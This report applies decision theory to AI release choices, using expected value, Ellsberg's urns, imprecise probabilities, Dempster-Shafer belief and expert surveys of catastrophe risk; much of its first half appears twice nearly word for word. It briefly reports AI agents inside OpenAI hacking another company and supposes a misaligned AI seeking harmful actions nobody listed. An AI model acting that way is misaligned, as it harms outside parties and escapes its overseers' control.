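# Decision rules for AI release when catastrophe probabilities cannot be estimated

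## The release decision and its missing probability

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. Under its best-known rule, which insurers, engineers and health agencies use routinely, the chooser weighs each option's possible results by their probabilities and picks the option with the best average. The rule works only if someone can supply those probabilities.

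Each time a company finishes training a large AI model, it must decide whether to sell access to anyone, restrict the model to a few vetted customers, or keep it in the laboratory. A model that writes software and explains biochemistry may be very valuable to its users. If its developers have misjudged it, it may also help someone make a weapon, or take harmful actions of its own on a scale too large to undo. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and researchers' estimates of its probability differ by factors of a hundred or more. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities. Each has its critics, and the rules can lead to different release decisions on the same facts.

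### Options, states and outcomes

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, break a decision into its usual parts: the options open to the decider, the possible states of the world, and a number for the value of each option in each state. The decider cannot choose the state and has to act without knowing which one is true.

The following example is invented and its units are arbitrary. A developer has three options and there are two states.

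| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Wide release | +100 | −10,000 |
| Limited release to vetted users | +40 | −1,000 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

Limited release cuts the benefit by more than half and the harm by nine tenths. The zeros in the bottom row rest on the assumption that no competitor releases a comparable model in the meantime. A developer who expected such a release would enter different numbers.

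Some choices need no probabilities. A decider can rule out any option that never does better than a rival and does worse in at least one state, and Dominitz and Manski report near consensus on that step. This rule eliminates none of the developer's three options, because wide release is best if the model is safe, withholding is best if it is dangerous, and limited release comes second in both cases. The developer therefore needs some way to weigh the two states against each other.

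Expected value is the standard way. It is the average of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Write p for the probability that the model is dangerous:

- wide release: 100(1 − p) − 10,000p = 100 − 10,100p
- limited release: 40(1 − p) − 1,000p = 40 − 1,040p
- withholding: 0

A break-even probability is the value of p at which two options have equal expected value. Wide and limited release break even when 100 − 10,100p = 40 − 1,040p, which gives p = 60/9,060, or 0.66%. Limited release and withholding break even at p = 40/1,040, or 3.85%. So wide release is best below 0.66%, limited release from there to 3.85%, and withholding above that. Wide release and withholding break even at p = 100/10,100, or 0.99%, which matters only to a developer who cannot restrict access.

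Now suppose the developer knows only that p lies somewhere between 0.1% and 5%.

| Probability of danger | Wide release | Limited release | Withholding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 39.0 | 0 | Wide release |
| 0.5% | 49.5 | 34.8 | 0 | Wide release |
| 1% | −1.0 | 29.6 | 0 | Limited release |
| 3% | −203 | 8.8 | 0 | Limited release |
| 5% | −405 | −12 | 0 | Withholding |

The range covers all three answers, but its width is only part of the problem, because the break-even points also depend on the stakes. If wide release of a dangerous model cost 100,000 instead of 10,000, wide and limited release would break even at a probability of about 0.06%. No probability in the range would then favour wide release, so the developer could rule it out without learning more about p.

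### Risk, deep uncertainty and possibilities nobody has listed

A casino does not know where the roulette ball will land, but it knows the exact odds. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this "risk". He used "uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them, as summarised in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). Later writers use the terms Knightian uncertainty, ambiguity and deep uncertainty, which Dominitz and Manski treat as synonyms. This report uses "deep uncertainty" to mean that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to outcomes.

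Scholars long disputed whether a probability can really be missing. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency requirements acts as if she had a probability for every state of the world, whether or not she has data. On that view, the developer's probability of catastrophe is never missing, because it can be inferred from the bets the developer would accept.

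Daniel Ellsberg replied in 1961 with an example involving two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other also holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed proportion. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one urn and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture. No probability of red in the unknown urn can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think red has less than an even chance in the unknown one, and if she also prefers it when betting on black, she must think the same of black. Both cannot be true, because the two chances must add up to one.

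Ellsberg's single-urn version produces the same conflict with three colours. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black for the same prize. Most also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls win. Yet the first choice treats red as more likely than black, and the second treats black as more likely than red, since yellow wins in both of the second pair of bets.

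Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, but later experimenters found the same pattern often enough that few people now dispute that people behave this way. There is still disagreement about whether it is a mistake. Savage's followers say it is, and would tell the developer to choose a single probability and act on it, but it is unclear which one to choose. Halfway between 0.1% and 5% on an ordinary scale is 2.55%, well inside the band for limited release. Halfway on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability, is 0.71%, just above the bottom of that band, and a slightly lower estimate would favour wide release. One response is to compute with a whole range of probabilities instead.

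Savage meant his theory for what he called a "small world", a situation simple enough for the decider to list every state and consequence in advance, and he thought it absurd to apply it literally to planning a picnic. Outside small worlds, the decider is missing some of the possibilities as well as their odds. Carpenter and colleagues argue that advanced AI is in this position, which they describe with John Kay and Mervyn King's phrase "radical uncertainty". Dominitz and Manski concede that decision theory as a whole has a similar limit. The decider has to specify the states beforehand, so the theory handles only unknowns that somebody has thought of.

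The example still has the problem, even though "safe" and "dangerous" together cover every possibility. Choosing the figure of −10,000 requires some idea of what the danger is and how bad it would be, and there is no reason to expect a harm that nobody has imagined to match that figure.

### Why the probability resists estimation

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident because they have records of many similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of similar cases a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction through AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build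 a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

Some events that have never happened do have defensible odds. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the probability of one because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Smaller AI incidents now occur too. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) recounts how some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026. But nobody has a law that connects the number of such incidents with the probability of one ten thousand times worse, and the asteroid estimate depends mainly on such a law.

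A record without catastrophes is limited evidence that the next release is safe. After n comparable releases without a catastrophe, the standard 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of one is roughly 3/n. A developer would therefore need about 450 such releases to show that the probability is under 0.66%, and about 3,000 to show that it is under 0.1%. But earlier releases are not comparable to the new one, because developers train a new model precisely so that it can do things the old ones could not. After the release, users also find new ways to prompt the model and connect it to new tools, so an estimate made before the launch may not fully apply to the system in use a few months later.

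More testing may not solve this either. Dominitz and Manski describe what econometricians call an identification problem, a gap in knowledge that does not shrink as the sample grows. In their example, a third of people do not answer a survey, and asking more people at the same response rate reveals nothing about those who refuse. Laboratory tests of a model have a similar limitation. A thousand more tests would improve the estimate of how the model behaves under test, but the developer would still have to assume something about how that behaviour carries over to millions of users with their own purposes. Manski warns more generally that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

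### Can policy rest on such estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. A forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, by a theory, or by a track record of good judgement. There are no past cases and no theory for AI catastrophe, so only the track record remains, and they deny that it can help.

The argument compares two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who predict separate sets of events with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates the probability of every event rarer than that, perhaps by a factor of thousands. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way to grade forecasts, each must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F is 95% likely to have the better score. Under the Brier score, another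 common measure, each must make about a trillion.

Those totals apply when F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, an examiner can compare them case by case, and most of the noise cancels. With the other assumptions unchanged, a rough calculation gives about a hundred thousand forecasts for the logarithmic rule, a thousand times fewer. That is still far more than anyone could collect, so the point holds, though less strongly.

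They also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also penalizes a forecaster without limit for saying 0% about something that then happens, but barely penalizes one who says 1% when the right probability was one in a million. Finally, they argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a hunch expressed as a percentage is not one.

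Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends assigning probabilities to events that happen only once. They present their own objection as an empirical one that better evidence could in theory remove.

The strongest objection, it seems to me, came from a reader of the essay, who argued that uncertainty weakens the case on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they have no better reference class for that claim than their opponents have for theirs. Their answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a position about who should bear the consequences of ignorance, and it does not reduce the ignorance. It also has less force when a company is deciding about its own product, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private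 decision makers.

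## The release decision and its missing probability

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result of a choice depends on facts the chooser does not know. Its best-known rule, used by insurers, engineers and health agencies, is to weight each possible result by its probability and choose the option with the best average. Using this rule requires an estimate of each probability.

Each time a company finishes training a large AI model, it must choose whether to sell access to anyone, restrict the model to a few customers it has checked, or keep it in the laboratory. A model that writes software and explains biochemistry may be very valuable to its users. If its developers have misjudged it, it may also help someone make a weapon, or itself cause large-scale harm that nobody can undo. No AI catastrophe has yet occurred, and experts' estimates of its probability differ by a factor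 of a hundred or more. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities. Each has critics, and the rules can lead to different choices on the same facts.

### Options, states and outcomes

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, break a decision into its usual parts: the decider's options, the possible states of the world, and a number for the value of each option in each state. The decider cannot choose the state and must act without knowing which one is true.

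The following example is invented and its units are arbitrary. A developer has three options and there are two states.

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Wide release | +100 | −10,000 |
| Limited release to vetted users | +40 | −1,000 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

Limited release gives up more than half of the benefit and avoids nine tenths of the harm. The zeros in the bottom row rest on the unstated assumption that no competitor releases a comparable model in the meantime. A developer who expected such a release would use different numbers.

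A decider can reject an option without knowing any probabilities if it never does better than a rival option and does worse than that rival in at least one state. Dominitz and Manski report near consensus on this rule. It eliminates none of the developer's options, because wide release is best if the model is safe, withholding is best if it is dangerous, and limited release is second best in both cases. The developer therefore needs some way to weigh the two cases against each other.

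Expected value is the standard way. It is the average of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Write p for the probability that the model is dangerous:

- wide release: 100(1 − p) − 10,000p = 100 − 10,100p
- limited release: 40(1 − p) − 1,000p = 40 − 1,040p
- withholding: 0

A break-even probability is the value of p at which two options have equal expected value. Wide and limited release break even when 100 − 10,100p = 40 − 1,040p, which gives p = 60/9,060, or 0.66%. Limited release and withholding break even at p = 40/1,040, or 3.85%. So wide release is best below 0.66%, limited release between 0.66% and 3.85%, and withholding above 3.85%. Wide release and withholding break even at p = 100/10,100, or 0.99%, which matters only to a developer who cannot restrict access.

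Now suppose the developer knows only that p lies somewhere between 0.1% and 5%.

| Probability of danger | Wide release | Limited release | Withholding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 39.0 | 0 | Wide release |
| 0.5% | 49.5 | 34.8 | 0 | Wide release |
| 1% | −1.0 | 29.6 | 0 | Limited release |
| 3% | −203 | 8.8 | 0 | Limited release |
| 5% | −405 | −12 | 0 | Withholding |

Each of the three answers is best for some probability in the range. The range's width is only part of the problem, because the break-even points also depend on the stakes. If the loss from widely releasing a dangerous model were 100,000 instead of 10,000, the break-even point between wide and limited release would be about 0.06%. No probability in the range would then favour wide release, so the developer could drop that option without learning more about p.

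### Risk, deep uncertainty and possibilities nobody has listed

A casino does not know where the roulette ball will land but knows the odds exactly. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this risk. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) summarises what Knight called uncertainty as cases in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Later writers speak of Knightian uncertainty, ambiguity or deep uncertainty, which Dominitz and Manski treat as synonyms. This report uses deep uncertainty to mean that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to outcomes.

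The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency requirements acts as if she had a probability for every possible state of the world, whether or not she has data. On that view, the developer's probability of catastrophe is never missing, because it can be inferred from the bets the developer would accept.

Daniel Ellsberg replied in 1961 with a thought experiment about two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed proportion. A player names a colour, draws from one urn and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture. No probability of red in the unknown urn can account for this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think that red has less than an even chance in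 the unknown one. If she also prefers the known urn when betting on black, she must think the same of black, but the two chances must add up to one.

Ellsberg's single-urn version produces the same conflict with three colours. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black for the same prize. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls win. Choosing red implies that red is more likely than black, while choosing "black or yellow" implies the reverse, since yellow wins under both options.

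Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, and later experimenters often found the same pattern. Theorists still dispute whether it is a mistake. Savage's followers think it is, and would tell the developer to settle on a single probability. But the choice of number can change the decision. The midpoint between 0.1% and 5% is 2.55% on an ordinary scale, well inside the band for limited release. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability, the midpoint is 0.71%, barely inside that band, and a slightly more optimistic developer would choose wide release. One response is to compute with the whole range of probabilities instead.

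Savage meant his theory only for what he called a "small world", a situation simple enough for the decider to list every state and every consequence in advance. He thought it absurd to apply the method literally to planning a picnic. Outside small worlds, the decider lacks the probabilities and doesn't know some of the possibilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue that advanced AI is in this position, which they call "radical uncertainty", a phrase borrowed from John Kay and Mervyn King. Dominitz and Manski similarly concede that decision theory as a whole requires the decider to specify the states beforehand, so it covers only unknowns that somebody has thought of.

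The example still has this problem, even though "safe" and "dangerous" cover every possibility. Choosing the figure of −10,000 requires some idea of what the danger is and how bad it would be, and there is no reason to expect a harm that nobody has imagined to match it.

### Why the probability resists estimation

Insurers can price a driver's accident risk because they have records of many similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of similar past cases a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction through AI has no reference class. Others have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a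 superintelligent system or lose control of it.

Researchers can defensibly estimate the probability of some events that nobody has witnessed. Astronomers have no record of an asteroid ending a civilisation, but they have data on thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can extrapolate. Smaller AI incidents now occur too. In the summer of 2026, some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, as the L.A. Times recounted in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But nobody has a law that relates the number of such incidents to the probability of one ten thousand times worse, and the asteroid estimate depends mostly on that kind of law.

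Past releases without a catastrophe give only limited evidence that the next one is safe. If n comparable releases have caused no catastrophe, a standard statistical bound puts the probability of catastrophe per release below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. A developer would therefore need about 450 such releases to show that the probability is under 0.66%, and about 3,000 to show that it is under 0.1%. But the earlier releases are not comparable to the new one, because developers train new models to do things the old ones could not. After a release, people also find new ways to prompt the model and connect it to new tools, so an estimate made before launch may no longer apply a few months later.

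More testing may not supply the missing probability either. Dominitz and Manski discuss what econometricians call an identification problem, a gap in knowledge that does not shrink as the sample grows. In July 2025 about a third of households did not respond to the main American labour survey, and surveying more households at the same response rate would provide no information about those that do not respond. Laboratory tests of a model have a similar limitation. Further tests give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves under test, but the developer still has to make assumptions about how that behaviour carries over to millions of users with their own purposes.

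### The case against using the estimates, and the replies

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use these estimates. Someone who offers a probability can justify it by past cases, by a theory, or by a track record of good judgement. AI catastrophe has no past cases and no theory to draw on, and they deny that a track record can help.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict separate sets of events with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always states the true probability, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. G therefore overstates the probability of every event that is less than 1% likely, sometimes by a factor of thousands. Even so, under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way to grade forecasts, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F is 95% likely to score better than G. Under the Brier score, another common measure,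 it takes about a trillion.

Those totals apply only if F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, an examiner can compare them case by case, which cancels most of the noise. With the other assumptions unchanged, a rough calculation then gives about a hundred thousand forecasts for the logarithmic rule. That is a thousand times fewer but still far too many to collect, so the point holds in a weaker form.

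Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule encourages high estimates too, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% when the true probability is one in a million loses almost nothing. Their last argument is political. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a hunch expressed as a percentage doesn't meet that standard.

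They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends assigning probabilities to one-off events. They describe their objection as empirical and say that better evidence could in theory remove it.

The strongest reply came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that the same uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they have no better reference class for that claim than their opponents have for theirs. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle decides which side should prevail when the risks are unknown, but it doesn't help estimate them. It also has less force when a company is deciding about its own product, and Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasts may help private decision makers.

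It is also hard to avoid assigning a probability altogether. A developer who maximizes expected value and prefers wide release to withholding acts as if p were below 0.99%, whether or not anyone in the company has said so. Defenders of the essay can answer that other decision rules exist, but they then need to defend those rules.

Others think rough estimates are good enough. One commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. This is true only if both probabilities fall on the same side of every break-even point. In the release example, limited release is the better choice at 2%, but withholding is better at 17%.

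The essay itself advises adopting policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. In the example, with wide release as the starting point, restricting access fails this test because at a 0.1% risk limited release is worth 39 and wide release is worth 89.9. The reader who objected proposed that a policy should also help if the risk is high. Leaving access open fails that condition because wide release is worth −405 at 5%, so no option passes both.

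### How far apart the experts are

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on existential risks. Narayanan and Kapoor quote its estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, while a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Superforecasters, people with proven records at prediction, gave a median of 0.38%. Hardly any participants moved towards the other group's view, although the organisers paid them for persuading one another.

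The institute returned to the subject in 2026, when it asked its standing expert panel, in the panel's ninth wave, for the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek retelling of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians from a late-spring survey that appears to be the same one.

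| AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The two groups' medians differ by only a factor of two or three, but medians don't show the spread within each group. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, across all its questions, came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Both groups also roughly doubled their probabilities when the institute asked them to assume rapid AI progress.

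In December 2024 the research organisation AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), the mean answer was 18% and the median 10%. Hanania reports, for what is evidently the same survey, that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, a quarter answered 25% or more, and some answered 100%. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted replied. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised AI Impacts' surveys for low response rates, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) answers that critics underrate the method. In an earlier exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned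 side put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical side's 0.12%.

None of these figures is the developer's p, because the respondents were estimating harm from all AI systems over decades, while p is the danger that one model adds if the company releases it. Some forecasters may also have given low numbers because they expect governments to step in, so it would be circular to use those numbers as a reason for governments not to step in.

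### Putting numbers on written scenarios

Carpenter and colleagues think analysts can do better than ask for one number about catastrophe in general. They model their approach on the US federal terrorism insurance programme, in which the government sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and requires them to estimate what they would have to pay. One example is a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over central Atlanta on a named date, with the wind speed and affected districts specified.

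*Dark Speculation* applies this to AI as a repeated cycle. An agency writes a story about a catastrophe, with actors, steps and at least some points where someone could have prevented it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often such an event would occur in a given period and how large the loss would be. The expected loss is the frequency multiplied by the average loss. The agency adds this figure to a running total, publishes it with the story, and writes the next one. An event that underwriters expect once in 500 years, with an average loss of 10,000 units, adds 20 units a year. An analyst who works only from past events, and who had a one-in-four chance of thinking of this event unaided, would count 5 of those 20 units on average and understate the risk by 15.

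The procedure's best feature is that it separates the people who imagine disasters from the underwriters who price them, so a story is not judged probable just because it is vivid. Its weak point is the underwriters' estimate. The terrorism exercise is mainly about losses, and insurers know a good deal about the cost of contaminated buildings. For AI the missing quantity is the frequency of catastrophe, and underwriters have no more past cases to estimate it from than forecasters do. In their basic treatment of error, Carpenter and colleagues assume that mistakes average out to zero, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Carpenter and colleagues separately show that sceptical underwriters correct over-anxious estimates, but only on the assumption that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. For the largest and rarest events, one might expect the errors to grow instead.

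Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot eliminate deep ambiguity, because some events are beyond anyone's imagination and the total leaves them out. Scenario writers tend to imagine events that resemble familiar disasters. A misaligned AI system might prefer precisely the harmful actions that nobody had written down, which is a reason to keep some scenarios private. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that, after working through many scenarios, analysts may become overconfident and underestimate those they missed.

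A small probability of catastrophe from unlisted scenarios can change the release decision. Suppose underwriters assign probabilities to a set of separate catastrophe scenarios for the developer's model, and these total 0.4%. Wide release then has an expected value of 59.6, against 35.8 for limited release. If unlisted scenarios add another 0.3 percentage points, limited release has the higher expected value. The underwriters have no way to tell the developer whether unlisted scenarios add that much.

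## Ranges in place of single probabilities (imprecise probabilities)

A developer who cannot defend a single probability of danger can use the full set or range of probabilities that the evidence allows and evaluate each option under each one. Philosophers and statisticians call this approach imprecise probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses two coins to illustrate the motive for ranges. One coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody has tossed the other, which may be biased. A person who must give one number will probably say 50% for both, although she knows far more about the first. With ranges, she can say 50% for the first and 0% to 100% for the second. Defenders of single numbers correctly reply that the difference already shows in how she learns, since one more toss will barely change her estimate for the first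 coin and will change her estimate for the second a lot. But this doesn't justify preferring to bet on the first coin, a preference like the one people show for the known mixture in Ellsberg's urns.

An option's lower expected value is its lowest expected value at any probability in the range, and its upper expected value is its highest. In the release example, each option's expected value changes linearly with p, so both extremes fall at the ends of the range.

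| | Lower expected value | Upper expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Wide release | −405 | 89.9 |
| Limited release | −12 | 39.0 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the two values is about 495 for wide release and 51 for limited release, so ignorance about p matters nearly ten times as much to a developer who releases widely.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, assumes that the choice does not change the probabilities. This holds in the example if "dangerous" describes the model as the developer trained it. If wide release could make the model dangerous, say because thousands of outsiders would modify it, the developer would need a separate probability range for each option.

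### Ruling options out

Several tests use the range only to eliminate options. Interval dominance removes an option if its upper expected value is below some rival's lower expected value. Over the range 0.1% to 5%, withholding has the highest lower expected value, which is 0. Wide and limited release both have upper expected values above 0, so the test removes nothing.

Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley developed for ranges of probabilities, compares two options at the same probability and removes one if the other has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Wide release does better than limited release at 0.1% and worse at 5%. Withholding does worse than either at 0.1% and better than either at 5%, so all three options stay. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to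 Amartya Sen's work in 1970.

E-admissibility, which I. J. Good and Isaac Levi proposed, keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. The break-even probabilities of 0.66% and 3.85% both lie between 0.1% and 5%, so each option is best in part of that range and the test again removes none of them.

Narrowing the range to 1%–3% changes the result. Wide release is then worth −203 to −1.0, limited release 8.8 to 29.6, and withholding 0. The lowest value for limited release exceeds the highest value for either alternative, so all three tests leave only limited release.

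The tests can also disagree. If the range is 0.7% to 3%, the upper expected value of wide release (29.3) is above the lower expected value of limited release (8.8), so interval dominance keeps both options. Maximality removes wide release, because limited release is better at every probability in that range, by between 3 and 212 units. Interval dominance is the weaker test because it compares wide release at 0.7% with limited release at 3%, though p must be the same for both options. Maximality seems clearly better on this point.

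The case for going further and using E-admissibility is less clear. In one of Troffaes's examples, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. The choices include a certain payment of 2.35, a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. At every probability some bet is worth more than 2.35, so E-admissibility removes the certain payment. No single bet is worth more than 2.35 throughout the range, so maximality keeps it. The same would be true of limited release if its harm were 5,000 instead of 1,000, because at every probability either wide release or withholding would be better, but neither would be better throughout the range.

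Levi's side can say that, whatever the probability turns out to be, one of the bets is better than the certain payment. A defender of the payment can reply that the person does not know which bet that is, and the payment protects her from guessing wrong. The payment also has the highest lower expected value of all the choices, so a developer who applied E-admissibility first could discard the option that a cautious decider wants.

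In the release example, a developer can use the break-even probabilities to see which evidence would help. Under maximality or E-admissibility, lowering the top of the range from 5% to below 3.85% rules out withholding, and raising the bottom from 0.1% to above 0.66% rules out wide release. The developer can also change the options. If stricter vetting cut the harm from limited release from 1,000 to 700, limited release would be worth 3 even at 5%, which would rule out withholding without any new evidence about p.

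### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A range shows which probabilities the evidence allows. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, separates evidence for a claim, evidence against it, and ignorance.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introduces the idea with a six-sided die. A player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The player's belief in a star on the next roll is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. The plausibility of a star is 1 minus the evidence against it. Two sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility is 4/6. These two figures are lower and upper bounds on the probability of a star, whatever the hidden sides show.

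Lohn estimates the probability at 1/3, the share of stars among the sides the player has seen. This assumes that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones. A player who gave each hidden side an even chance of a star would estimate 5/12.

The method used to turn a range into a single probability can change the release decision. Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. A range of 0.1% to 5% becomes 0.1%, 95% and 4.9%. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties, which gives 0.105% and favours wide release. Splitting the ignorance equally between danger and safety gives 2.55%, which favours limited release.

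Lohn also uses the three numbers to reinterpret disagreements between experts. In one study, a concerned group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Both groups could have the same belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would reach their figure if they had strong evidence against catastrophe and 50% ignorance, and the concerned group would reach theirs if they had almost no evidence either way and 99.8% ignorance. The published probabilities aren't enough to tell whether the groups meant this. Lohn therefore proposes also asking forecasters how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

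Combining several experts' judgments is harder. Lohn supposes that one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and calculates the combined result under different interpretations of the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
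| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

If each expert's remaining weight counts as belief in no catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict between them. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. If a developer treated these results as limits on p, Dempster's rule would leave withholding as the only option, while Yager's rule would also leave limited release.

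Lohn warns that this reading is not always safe. When the remainders mean ignorance, the 15% expert allows any probability from 15% up, and the 20% expert allows any from 20% up. Both therefore accept a probability of 25%, which is below their combined belief of 32%. The rules combine the experts' evidence as if it were independent. For experts who have read the same articles, and so are not independent, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is closer to averaging. With both experts discounted to 30% reliability, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 7.8% and pooling gives 5.2%.

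Lohn concedes that these methods can produce strange and varied results, and that belief may turn out less accurate than probability because analysts have more practice with probability. The two extra questions seem useful even to someone who never applies a combination rule.

### Where a range comes from

The release example assumes its range, but a real developer would have to justify both ends. Econometricians have a method for this called partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls a quantity partially identified if the data and some credible assumptions rule out some of its logically possible values but leave more than one.

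Surveys with missing answers are the simplest case. Suppose a third of the sample does not answer, and 6% of those who do are unemployed. If none of the nonrespondents are unemployed, the overall rate is 4%. If all of them are, it is 37.3%. The width of the range equals the share of missing answers.

A developer could apply the same arithmetic to its tests. Suppose the tests support a 0.1% probability of danger under the conditions they reproduced, and the developer is 95% sure that real use will resemble those conditions but knows nothing about the probability of danger if it doesn't. The overall probability of danger is then between 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095% and 0.095% + 5% = 5.095%, which is very close to the range in the example.

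Stronger assumptions shrink the range. The developer could assume that untested conditions are like tested ones, which narrows the range to exactly 0.1% and favours wide release. Survey researchers often make the equivalent assumption that people who do not answer resemble those who do. But stronger assumptions also make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

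The developer could make an intermediate assumption, for example that the probability of danger in untested conditions is at most 10%. The range then runs from 0.095% to 0.595%, and wide release is best throughout. If a critic allows up to 15%, the top of the range rises to 0.845%, and limited release is not ruled out. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the probability in untested conditions could exceed roughly 11%. That question is still hard to answer, but it is narrower than the question of how likely a catastrophe is.

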